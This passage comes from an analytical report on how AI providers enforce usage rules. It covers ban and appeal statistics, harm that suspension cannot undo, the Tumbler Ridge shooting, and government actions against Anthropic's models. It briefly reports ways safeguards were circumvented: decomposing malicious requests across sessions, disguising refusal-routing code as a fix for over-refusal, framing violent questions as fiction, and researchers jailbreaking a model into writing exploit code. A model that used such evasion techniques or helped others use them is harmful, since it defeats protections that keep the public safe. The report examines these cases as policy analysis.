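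Anthropic doesn't publish who appealed. Some of the 356,000 appeals that didn't succeed may have come from operators with hundreds of banned accounts, who lose almost nothing by appealing every ban. But a 90% failure rate could also mean that reviewers reject honest customers' appeals without looking closely.

It would be just as wrong to conclude that only 0.37% of bans were mistakes, because that figure leaves out everyone who was wrongly banned and either didn't appeal or lost. If *O* is the number of overturned bans, *a* the share of wrongly banned customers who appeal and *s* the share of their appeals that succeed, the number of wrongful bans is:

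*O* / (*as*)

This assumes that every overturned ban was a mistake. The next table applies the formula to the 42,000 bans overturned in early 2026, using three guesses about how wrongly banned customers behave and how well Anthropic handles their appeals.

| Wrongly banned customers who appeal | Their appeals that succeed | Wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 93,000 | 0.8% |
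| 20% | 70% | 300,000 | 2.6% |
| 5% | 50% | 1,680,000 | 15% |

All three rows are consistent with Anthropic's published totals. A business whose product has gone offline will probably appeal, but someone who loses a free account they have used twice may just open another. The first row may therefore be more accurate for integrators and the last for casual users.

Timing also makes the rates less precise. Anthropic may decide in July on an appeal it received in June, so some of the 398,000 appeals may still have been pending when the period ended. If so, the success rate among decided appeals may have been higher than 10.6%.

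The jump in successful appeals could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, or that it got better at correcting them. It may also have restored some accounts that it had reasonably banned, because the owners later proved their identity.

### Why bans rose eightfold

Anthropic hasn't explained the rise in bans. Fake accounts are an obvious possible cause, but the known distillation campaigns account for very few of the bans. The 24,000 accounts covered in Miller's *Anthropic Identifies Illicit Campaigns Targeting Its AI Models* (2026) and Alibaba's almost 25,000 together equal less than 0.5% of the bans in early 2026. Spammers and resellers could have opened many more fake accounts, but Anthropic hasn't published a total.

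Appeals rose by 346,000, or about 3.5% of the 9.95 million additional bans, which is almost exactly the earlier rate. If nearly all of those bans had hit throwaway accounts that nobody cared about, the number of appeals should have stayed near 52,000. Fake accounts could still be the main cause of the increase in bans if their operators appeal automatically, or if such accounts made up just as large a share of earlier bans.

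Anthropic also gained users, but growth alone could explain the rise only if the number of accounts had increased about eightfold in six months. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic doesn't publish the number of accounts alongside the bans. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the 13 AI companies it assessed gave detailed usage statistics for their main model.

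Other evidence points more directly to stricter enforcement. Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026), a saved comparison of two versions of an Anthropic help page, shows that the company was rolling out identity checks by mid-April. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* reported that Anthropic was expanding its detection systems and closing accounts that broke its rules. This followed reports that companies including Ant Financial and ByteDance had accessed Claude through foreign subsidiaries, Microsoft's cloud and VPNs.

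Stricter detection could also explain the higher success rate of appeals, because it tends to cause more false alarms. But neither source gives the number of accounts Anthropic closed because of these changes, so their share of the increase is unknown.

A change in what Anthropic counts is a less likely cause. Its first two updates describe bans for breaking the usage policy, while the last two also mention its terms of service and its rules on supported countries. Comparing 2024 with 2026 is therefore risky, but bans rose eightfold between two half-years whose updates used the same wording.

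### What a ban total can hide

Anthropic's published total of banned accounts combines API customers with people who use its own chatbot. Banning the developer of a tutoring app with 50,000 pupils adds one to the total, as does banning an unused free account. The total excludes warnings, usage limits and blocked requests.

The published totals aren't broken down by reason either. Anthropic evidently records reasons for some bans, since its researchers studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity, but readers can't tell how many of the 11.4 million bans were for that reason.

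Repeat offenders make the total number of bans especially hard to interpret, because the most successful response can produce the smallest total. Suppose a fraud gang always keeps ten accounts open and replaces each one as soon as the provider closes it. If the provider takes 30 days to find an account, it will ban 60 in 180 days. If it takes three days, it will ban 600, although the gang has ten accounts open throughout. If the provider instead identifies the gang, closes all ten accounts together and keeps it from returning, it will ban only ten.

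Readers also can't tell from the published figures how much harm the bans prevented. A ban may stop a fraud before it has any victims, come after the money is gone, or send the operator to another provider. Estimating this would require evidence of what violators did before and after losing access.

Revenue gives a better idea of how much violators matter to Anthropic. The company estimated that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). The estimate appeared in its S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public. It covers violations of either Anthropic's usage policies or its commercial terms, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026).

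So at least some violators were paying customers, and together they paid a lot. The estimate covers only violators that Anthropic identified, and it might include all of a large business's spending even if only one of its projects was prohibited. This revenue also gives Anthropic a financial reason to be lenient, as the company acknowledged when it warned investors that stricter enforcement could slow its growth.

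### Child-safety and European reports

Anthropic's child-safety figures are more informative than its ban totals because they show how it found the material. It sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, in which software compares an uploaded image with a database of known abuse images. A classifier that looks for new abuse images led to another 2,018. A further 193 reports concerned other offences such as grooming, and the remaining 254 have no published category.

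This breakdown can be used to estimate how much of the latest increase came from the new classifier. Anthropic had reported 421 pieces of content in late 2024, 613 in early 2025 and 5,005 in late 2025. The total then rose by roughly 10,000, and the classifier produced 2,018 reports, at most about a fifth of that rise. The comparison is approximate because Anthropic switched from counting pieces of content to counting reports, and one report can cover several pieces. No similar estimate is possible for the eightfold rise in bans.

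These figures cover only Anthropic's own services, so they don't show how much abuse material passes through integrators' products.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires many online services to report on how they moderate content. Anthropic has published a report for May to December 2025, but it covers only certain features of Claude.ai and excludes the API. The company noted that the official format is "not always suitable" for such a service. The law was written mainly for services such as social networks and online shops. Google has to report on YouTube, Microsoft on LinkedIn and Meta on Facebook, but how often Meta removes Facebook posts doesn't show how it treats developers who misuse its models.

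### What other providers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index allows a rough comparison between providers. Wan and colleagues scored each company out of 100, with one point for each kind of information it disclosed well enough. Five points concern usage policies: who may use the model, what they may use it for, how the company enforces the policy, enforcement statistics, and regional differences.

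All 13 companies earned the first two points, so readers can work out from each company's total how many of the two enforcement points it could have earned.

| Company | Usage-policy points, out of 5 | Points for enforcement methods and statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | Both |
| Google | 4 | At least one |
| Amazon | 4 | At least one |
| OpenAI | 3 | At most one |
| xAI | 3 | At most one |
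| Meta | 2 | Neither |
| Microsoft | Not scored | Declined to take part |

Anthropic was the only company to earn all five points. It hadn't prepared a report for the researchers, so they assembled one mostly from public sources. Full marks show only that Anthropic disclosed enough to meet the Index's standard. A company can earn the statistics point without showing how quickly it acts or how often it is wrong. The 2025 edition also replaced earlier questions about appeals and about whether companies justify their decisions, so explaining an appeals process no longer raises a company's score.

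OpenAI disclosed less about enforcement in 2025 than in 2024. In 2024, it cited the system card for GPT-4, which described automated classifiers, human reviewers, warnings, suspensions and investigations of unusual API traffic. The system card for o3, the model assessed in 2025, says only that the model can refuse to use its image generator when a prompt may break the rules. OpenAI's help pages describe its procedures in more detail, but not how often it uses them.

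The Index's average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall comes from new and stricter questions and a different set of companies. But seven of the nine companies assessed in both years also scored lower.

A 2026 study by the non-profit Partnership on AI examined how 13 providers, including Microsoft, report on the effects of their models. One of the four practices it assessed was reporting incidents and policy violations. Smith (2026) summarised the findings in *Report on foundation model impacts released*, writing that the public knows more than ever about how people use these models but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Threat-intelligence reports can't show how common they are because they cover only selected cases.

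### The figures an outsider would need

A provider could make its enforcement much easier to judge by publishing seven sets of figures every half-year.

| Figures | Why they matter |
|---|---|
| Active accounts, warnings, suspensions and bans, with API customers listed separately | Shows whether bans are rising faster than use, and how the provider treats integrators |
| Bans by reason | Separates fake sign-ups from weapons work, fraud and careless products |
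| Median time from first violation to action, and the time for the slowest tenth of cases | Shows how long violators could do harm; a median alone would hide the longest-running operations |
| Number of separate operators banned, and the share found again within 90 days | Shows whether bans keep people out or only make them change accounts |
| Wrongful bans in a random sample | Includes customers who never appealed |
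| Violators in a random sample of accounts that raised no flags | Gives an idea of how much the provider misses |
| Appeals received, decided and still waiting, with typical waiting times | Shows whether a wrongly banned business can recover in time |

The fifth would settle most of the argument over Anthropic's appeals. Suppose reviewers checked 2,000 randomly chosen bans and found 40 wrong. The estimated error rate would be 2%, plus or minus about 0.6 percentage points. Across 11.4 million bans, that would mean between about 160,000 and 300,000 mistakes, a far narrower range than the appeals can provide. At ten minutes per ban, one person could finish the review in just over eight weeks.

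Looking for missed violators is harder. If one unflagged account in 1,000 breaks the rules, a sample of 2,000 would contain only two on average. The provider would need to take a larger sample, or include more accounts from riskier groups and correct for this in its estimate. It couldn't review the past traffic of customers with zero data retention.

Providers might object that publishing detection times would help violators plan, but a six-month delay and broad categories would reduce that risk.

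An independent auditor would still be useful, because a provider that classifies its own mistakes can lower its reported error rate by defining mistakes narrowly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues more generally that transparency is often insufficient without "supplementary verification mechanisms". The auditor could draw the random samples itself and ask some of the banned customers for their side.

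## Harm that suspension does not prevent or undo

Suspending an account, even when fully justified, stops its future requests but can't take back the answers the provider has already sent. A fraud victim doesn't get the money back, and a program that the model wrote keeps running. The customer may also carry on with a different model.

### How much harm comes before the cut-off

If an operation does harm at a steady rate, the harm before the cut-off depends on that rate and on how long the provider takes to act. With *r* for the harmful uses per day, and *d*, *c* and *n* for the days spent on detection, decision and notice, the total is:

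*r* × (*d* + *c* + *n*)

The fake dating apps sent about 169,000 messages a day. Suppose, as an assumption, that the provider took 30 days to detect them, decided that same day to suspend them, and then gave the seven days' notice that OpenAI usually allows under its GPT-5 process. The apps would send more than 6.2 million messages before losing access. No provider would knowingly give a scam a week's notice, but it might give that notice to an integrator that looked honest.

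The table changes one part of the calculation at a time.

| Change | Reform that could bring it about | Messages before cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 6.2 million |
| No notice | Suspending first and investigating afterwards | 5.1 million |
| Detection in 15 days instead of 30 | Purpose checks at sign-up, user identifiers, tips from other providers | 3.7 million |
| Half the daily rate | Tighter limits on new accounts, or blocking half the requests | 3.1 million |
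| Three days for a decision | Careful human review before acting | 6.7 million |

Dropping the notice period prevents only 19% of the messages, because most of the delay comes from detection. Three days of human review add about half a million messages, which is a reasonable tradeoff if the review keeps honest customers from being banned.

If the operation's daily messages doubled every week, just over half of all its messages would come in the last seven days, so dropping the notice would prevent more harm than acting a week into a steady operation. Limits on new accounts also help more when an operation is growing, because they slow the growth.

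Counting messages works for chat scams, where each message does a little harm, but works badly for hacking, because intruders can do serious damage in a few hours. Anthropic reported that in one attack, suspected affiliates of the data-theft group ShinyHunters went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A provider that took a day to detect each attacker would have been too late to stop the three-hour attack.

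### The surveillance platform in Mali

A consultant, probably based in Bamako, used a single Claude subscription to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform, Lakana 360, monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, and can recognise people by their voices when they change SIM cards. It also flags people who use encryption or VPNs and tries to infer when people are meeting in secret.

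A language model writes an intelligence file on any phone number an officer enters. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant designed the platform to work without one. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures, journalists and activists.

Anthropic banned the consultant, which ended the use of Claude for the design work. But the intelligence service had installed the platform on its own premises with a local language model. According to Anthropic, bans "do not affect the deployed product".

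A talking bear needs the provider's model for every answer, so a ban silences it at once. Lakana 360 needed Claude only while the consultant was writing the software. The ban may make the platform harder to repair or extend, though the consultant could use another coding model for that. In the delay calculation, the harm from a product like this continues after the ban for as long as the software runs.

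Anthropic therefore had to recognise the platform while the consultant was still building it, which is difficult because much of the work resembles ordinary telecoms or database programming. Two Iranian surveillance units benefited from the same gap in Anthropic's safeguards. Claude refused their explicit requests to profile people, but the safeguards let through many of their requests for software to do the profiling.

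The Yemeni weapons group that test-fired a guided rocket also kept a flight-simulation toolkit it had built before its ban. The toolkit works offline and doesn't use Claude. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon, so the toolkit may be worth less to the group than Lakana 360 is to Mali's intelligence service.

### Moving to another model

An integrator that still needs a model can often replace the one it lost, as FoloToy apparently did. If the dating-app studio in the earlier example needed two days to connect another model, it would send about 340,000 fewer messages, roughly 5% of the 6.2 million it had already sent.

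A banned operator is especially safe using an open-weight model, because no provider can switch it off. Anthropic's Jacob Klein said the company had seen operators move to open models after its safeguards or bans caused them too much trouble, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026).

Some operators prepare for suspension by setting up other models. A Chinese researcher used Claude to build software for planning attacks on air defences, and connected the software to a second model on an internal network. The developer of the platform that served life scientists in unsupported countries set it up to send biology prompts to more permissive models if Claude would refuse them, and wrote a test that failed if any of those prompts reached Claude.

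Claude wrote much of this code because the developer had described the task as a way to deal with excessive refusals. Anthropic had banned the platform's accounts in May 2026 and worked with partners to take down its relay networks, but the operator returned within days. The chikungunya research that had prompted the investigation also continued.

How much an operator loses by switching to an open model depends on the task. None of the surveillance operations in Anthropic's September report used the company's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. An open model could be well behind the best commercial ones and still be good enough for such work. The average gap between open and closed models is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular operator could manage with an open one.

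A researcher in a country where Anthropic does not offer Claude spent several weeks using it to plan experiments on how a highly dangerous form of bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher did all of it with two weaker ones, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Claude Haiku 4.5. They exchanged thousands of messages, but Anthropic judged that the models' help was mainly clerical and far less than a stronger model could have given.

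Anthropic was assessing its own safeguards, and outsiders can't check its estimate. Still, losing a strong model plausibly matters most for difficult scientific work. In that case, a ban delays the work until an open model can do it. A ban may delay someone who uses a model to chat as an invented person on a dating app for only the days needed to reconnect the software.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

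OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar from ChatGPT eight months before she attacked her family and a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five pupils and a teacher at the local secondary school before killing herself. Bond (2026) reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that the attack injured about two dozen other people.

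She had a consumer account and was not an API customer, but her case is the best-documented example of a provider banning someone for violent content and then losing track of them.

OpenAI's automated system flagged Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, and staff considered whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. OpenAI closed the account but didn't contact the police. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the authorities released her name.

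After a ban, a provider normally has no more messages from the person to read. In this case, she was still using ChatGPT, so any later signs of planning may still have reached OpenAI. But the company did not connect her new messages to the earlier ban. Its existing system for recognising people who return after a ban for violence missed her. A reviewer who saw both accounts would have had much more reason to call the police than one who saw either alone.

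In September, the American magazine Mother Jones published what it said were excerpts from her conversations, without disclosing its sources. It reported that ChatGPT had given her tactical advice on mass killing and, on the second account, had told her how to get around its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) says OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment. If the Mother Jones report is accurate, both the ban and the model's refusals failed.

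Instead of banning an account immediately, a provider can leave it open and keep watching. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that cybersecurity teams sometimes avoid alerting an attacker so that they can learn who the attacker is and how to keep them out. This can make sense for a few days with a fraud network, particularly if investigators are close to finding its other accounts. It is much harder to defend for a teenager describing gun violence, since the model might help her in the meantime. Reviewers who are worried enough to keep watching someone like this probably have enough reason to ask the police for advice.

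The problem would have been worse if Van Rootselaar had used an integrator's app built on OpenAI's model. OpenAI might have had only a scrambled user code, with no name to give the police unless the integrator identified her. Suspending the integrator would also have stopped OpenAI from monitoring everyone else who used the app.

### When to tell the police

CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-law clinic, argued after the shooting that restricting access doesn't settle what a company must do when it detects alarming behaviour. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) quotes OpenAI's standard in 2025, which was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

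OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that under the new rules the company would refer the June 2025 account to the police. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March Solomon asked OpenAI to re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year and consider whether the national police, the RCMP, should see it.

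It is disputed whether the old threshold was the problem. On 2 September, people who had been at the school filed 30 complaints against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a US federal court. They allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the conversations a credible threat and recommended telling the RCMP, but that the public relations team overruled them.

OpenAI denies this. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Bond that it was "absolutely false" that Chris Lehane, the head of that team, had been involved in the decision. If the complaints are right, looser criteria would not be enough, because executives could overrule those too. The company would also have to protect its investigators' decisions from the people who manage its reputation.

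Altman has apologised for not alerting the police. Later in September, British Columbia announced its own lawsuit in California over OpenAI's failure to report the threats (Rossland Telegraph, *Attorney General's statement on B.C. filing legal action against OpenAI*, 2026).

A lower threshold would also lead providers to report many more harmless people to the police. Suppose a provider bans 10,000 users a year for violent content, and five of them are planning a real attack. If it reported all of them, the police would get 2,000 reports for each attacker. If reviewers could narrow the list to 200 people and still include four of the five, the police would get 50 reports for each attacker. They could probably look into 200 people, but one attacker would still go unreported. These numbers are invented, and the real ones could be much better or worse.

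The people wrongly reported might include novelists and angry but harmless teenagers. A police visit could frighten or even endanger them. Others might stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, and then it could not direct them to help.

Geist proposes requiring AI companies to be more transparent instead of requiring them to report users to the police. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the shooting exposed the risk of letting companies regulate themselves when the law could require them to report violent threats. Governments could start by making companies publish their criteria for referring people to the police and the number of people they refer. They could then see how many harmless people a reporting law was likely to affect before passing one.

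The main figures on OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page already include 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material in the first half of 2026 and 28 emergency requests from governments for user data. But an emergency request helps only when the authorities are already worried about someone. In June 2025, OpenAI had the information that mattered, and the police had no reason to ask for it.

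### What bans still achieve

Banning an operator is still usually better than leaving the account open, because the operator then has to find another account or model. Some will give up, especially those with little money or technical skill.

Investigations that end in bans also help providers detect later offenders. After studying 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity, Anthropic updated its classifiers to find the highest-risk attackers and began looking for more of the behaviour they shared. It also introduced classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development, and used lessons from its weapons cases to improve its safeguards.

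Evidence from one provider can also help another. OpenAI told Anthropic about an operator who kept returning to its platform, and Anthropic then found an account producing political posts for Kenya in batches of exactly 50. When Anthropic removed the account, the posts had not spread beyond a network of fake accounts and local influencers. The lead came from OpenAI's investigation and its willingness to share what it found, not from closing the account. A provider that bans thousands of accounts automatically and studies none of them would learn much less.

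Bans probably deter established companies more than criminals, because companies have a reputation to lose. Delphi and FoloToy both changed their practices after OpenAI suspended them, though bad publicity may have mattered as much as losing access.

There is little public evidence on whether bans reduce misuse overall, but researchers could gather more. For the dating apps, they could count active profiles and new reviews each week before and after the ban, and compare them with similar apps that used another company's model. If activity fell but recovered within ten days, the ban only disrupted the apps briefly. If it never recovered, researchers would need to check whether Apple and Google had removed the apps, because Anthropic had alerted both companies and the removals might explain the drop.

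### Controls that act earlier

Request-level blocks avoid much of the delay because they act before the user receives an answer. O'Brien and colleagues argued for automatic blocks when harm could follow instantly, as with instructions for designing a new pathogen. In the earlier calculation, blocking 80% of harmful requests from the first day would cut the total from 6.2 million messages to about 1.2 million with no other changes.

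A filter would probably have blocked very few of the dating apps' messages, though, because each looked like ordinary role-play. Splitting a project into parts also weakens filters. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but its safeguards were less consistent when the developer divided the work into smaller tasks across several sessions.

In biology, a reviewer can fully understand a request and still find it hard to judge. Anthropic described two researchers who used Claude to study or redesign toxins, work that could lead to new painkillers or to weapons. Anthropic had designed its filters to allow most of this work. It concluded that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is through trusted access, where it can consider who the customer is as well as what they ask.

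Trusted access is one form of staged release, in which a provider gives a new model or capability to a small group before offering it more widely. If the model turns out to be dangerous, fewer people can misuse it while the provider learns how to respond. Anthropic found large campaigns to distil its public models but has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which the general public can't use. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since the restriction means few people had a chance to try. Honest researchers outside the group have to wait or use a weaker model.

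O'Brien and colleagues also considered models that have passed their tests and are already in thousands of products. In one of their examples, someone shows that such a model can help design a dangerous new pathogen. The company calls an emergency meeting, then restricts the model to customers with safety-critical services. Everyone else goes back to the previous model until the company has fixed the problem.

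Rolling back a model has a major advantage over banning accounts, because it takes the dangerous capability away from people the provider hasn't detected. The provider must still make sure the older model lacks the same flaw, and a rollback doesn't erase dangerous answers that people have already saved.

A rollback also affects every honest customer. O'Brien and colleagues noted that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many products depended on either. They expected companies to become less willing to withdraw models as customers built more on them, partly because those customers might move to a competitor. They recommended agreeing on a fallback in advance, such as an older model, simpler software or human staff, and writing it into the contract.

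| Control | When it acts | Works on abusers the provider hasn't found? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request-level block | Before the answer arrives | Yes, if the request looks harmful | False refusals |
| Staged release | Before most people get access | Yes, by excluding them | Honest outsiders have to wait |
| Rollback to an older model | After the provider finds a danger | Yes | Every customer loses the newer model |
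| Account suspension | After the provider finds the abuser | No | The product's honest users lose it |

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeated the proposals as one layer of a broader defence. By 2026, providers were using many of the milder measures that O'Brien and colleagues listed, including bans, usage limits, output filters and lists of approved customers. OpenAI's GPT-5 process can work as a rollback for a single customer, who loses access to the newer model but may keep an older one.

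It is less clear how far providers have prepared to roll back a model for everyone. Their published enforcement rules mostly concern individual customers. A clinic that uses a model to translate patients' answers would need to know whether the provider considered its use critical to safety, how long it would have to switch to the older version, and whether its software worked with that version. It could test the older version now, without waiting for the provider to publish a plan.

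## Cut-offs for political or commercial reasons, and customers' protections

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from every customer, three days after releasing them, although it considered both safe to offer. The US Commerce Department had ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using the models. Fable 5 came back 19 days later. Providers have also cut off a military unit because of how it used their services, and a company because it was a competitor.

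### The order against Fable 5

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees, and gave no specific details of the security concern. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the department also threatened criminal charges in the letter.

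Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Even with a passport on file for every API customer, it would not have known the nationality of those customers' end users. Tech Policy Press noted that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose, but Anthropic probably had no other way to comply that evening.

The ban disrupted integrators more than people using Anthropic's own apps. New chats in the apps moved automatically to another Claude model, but API requests for Fable 5 returned an error, and 9to5Mac reported that Anthropic told developers to switch their software to a different model. More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban, arguing that it took the best models away from those defending computer systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s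 AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

Legion LegalTech, an American integrator that makes software for drafting legal documents and managing cases, sued in a federal court in Washington on 23 June to overturn the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. It employed developers in Canada, so it would have been affected even if Anthropic had been able to sort users by nationality. Legion sued the government rather than Anthropic because Anthropic "took no independent action to restrict Legion’s access", according to the complaint quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

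Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and called the model integral to its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The second claim is doubtful because the model had been on sale for only three days. An integrator that had spent a year building on a model would have had a much stronger case.

### What prompted the order and what ended it

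The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells its models. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Rozenshtein (2026) quotes him in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* as saying the technique allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic called the findings minor and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit.

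Anthropic was defending its own product, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test. The government's case is harder to check. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the order rested on an evaluation of the model's risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to another part of the department. S&P Global (2026) also reported that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed the order, a step Kessler said the law didn't require.

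On 26 June, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026).

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so integrators got back a slightly less useful model. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, quicker warnings about jailbreaks and computing power for research.

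Kessler told the committee that AI companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the president's framework for sharing new models before release. The framework is formally voluntary, but a company may not feel free to decline after seeing a competitor lose its best model for 19 days.

### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The department has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips to China, but Just Security called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

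The legal question is whether a person who types a prompt and reads the answer has received an export. Under American law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A model's weights would probably qualify as controlled technology. But Fable 5's weights never leave the servers, so a rule about weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff.

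Rozenshtein considered two ways Commerce could reach ordinary users. It could treat dangerous answers as controlled technology, because the rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items. It could also treat any use of the model as an export, which he thought much less certain. Export controls haven't traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet, and the House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend them to remote access.

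He was writing before the letter became public and found the government's authority plausible on its face. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined the published letter and cast more doubt on that authority. Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in a defined group of countries, including Russia and China, but restricted foreigners from all countries. It also targeted the models themselves, which weakens the argument that particular answers were the controlled technology.

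Commerce could argue that giving a foreign lab access to a model amounts to handing it over, because the lab can distil it. The essay answers by analogy with ordinary software. Giving a foreigner a program that runs on a computer doesn't count as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. That is a much easier way to get the technology than distilling a model, so if it is allowed, it is difficult to argue that a chatbot's answers are different.

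Four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem, what standard the department had applied, whether other models met it and who could restore access. A suspended integrator would want to ask its provider nearly the same questions.

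### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic was already in court against another part of the government, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. The department had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's contracts barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to accept that language, and the company refused. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth then formally declared the use of Claude a supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. President Trump had already told every federal agency to stop using them.

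In this dispute, the department dropped Anthropic on the grounds that Anthropic could cut off its access. Government lawyers argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or send a harmful update during a military operation if the company disapproved of what the armed forces were doing.

Anthropic told the appeals court that once the Pentagon had deployed a model, the company could not see how it was used, had no technical means to control it and had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The company added that the department could test models before deploying them. In a classified network, the customer has the control that Anthropic normally has over API access.

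If this is accurate, Anthropic's limits on military use were promises that it could neither monitor nor enforce by cutting off access. It could sue or refuse to supply the next version, and the model's training might lead it to refuse some requests. The department would still have had reason to worry that Anthropic might withhold future models, though this would affect it more slowly than sabotage during a battle.

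The two designations were made under different laws, as the company's appeal brief explains (Anthropic, 2026), and two courts reached different results on them. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin set one aside on 27 August. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) described the government's supporting record as "slim". On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the department's view of the risk.

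The appeals court had earlier refused to suspend that designation while the case was pending. It weighed the government's wartime needs against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would probably rehear the case.

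Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the best argument for the department, and it doesn't depend on a kill switch. He objects that the San Francisco court gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical software reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a poor reason to stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the military, as the court found the government had done. Anthropic said the law let Hegseth restrict Claude only in the department's own contracts. A ban on all business with Anthropic would force an integrator that sells to both the army and hospitals to rebuild its hospital product too.

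### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense. The previous month, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call had jointly reported that the military's surveillance agency, Unit 8200, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with much of the data held in the Netherlands.

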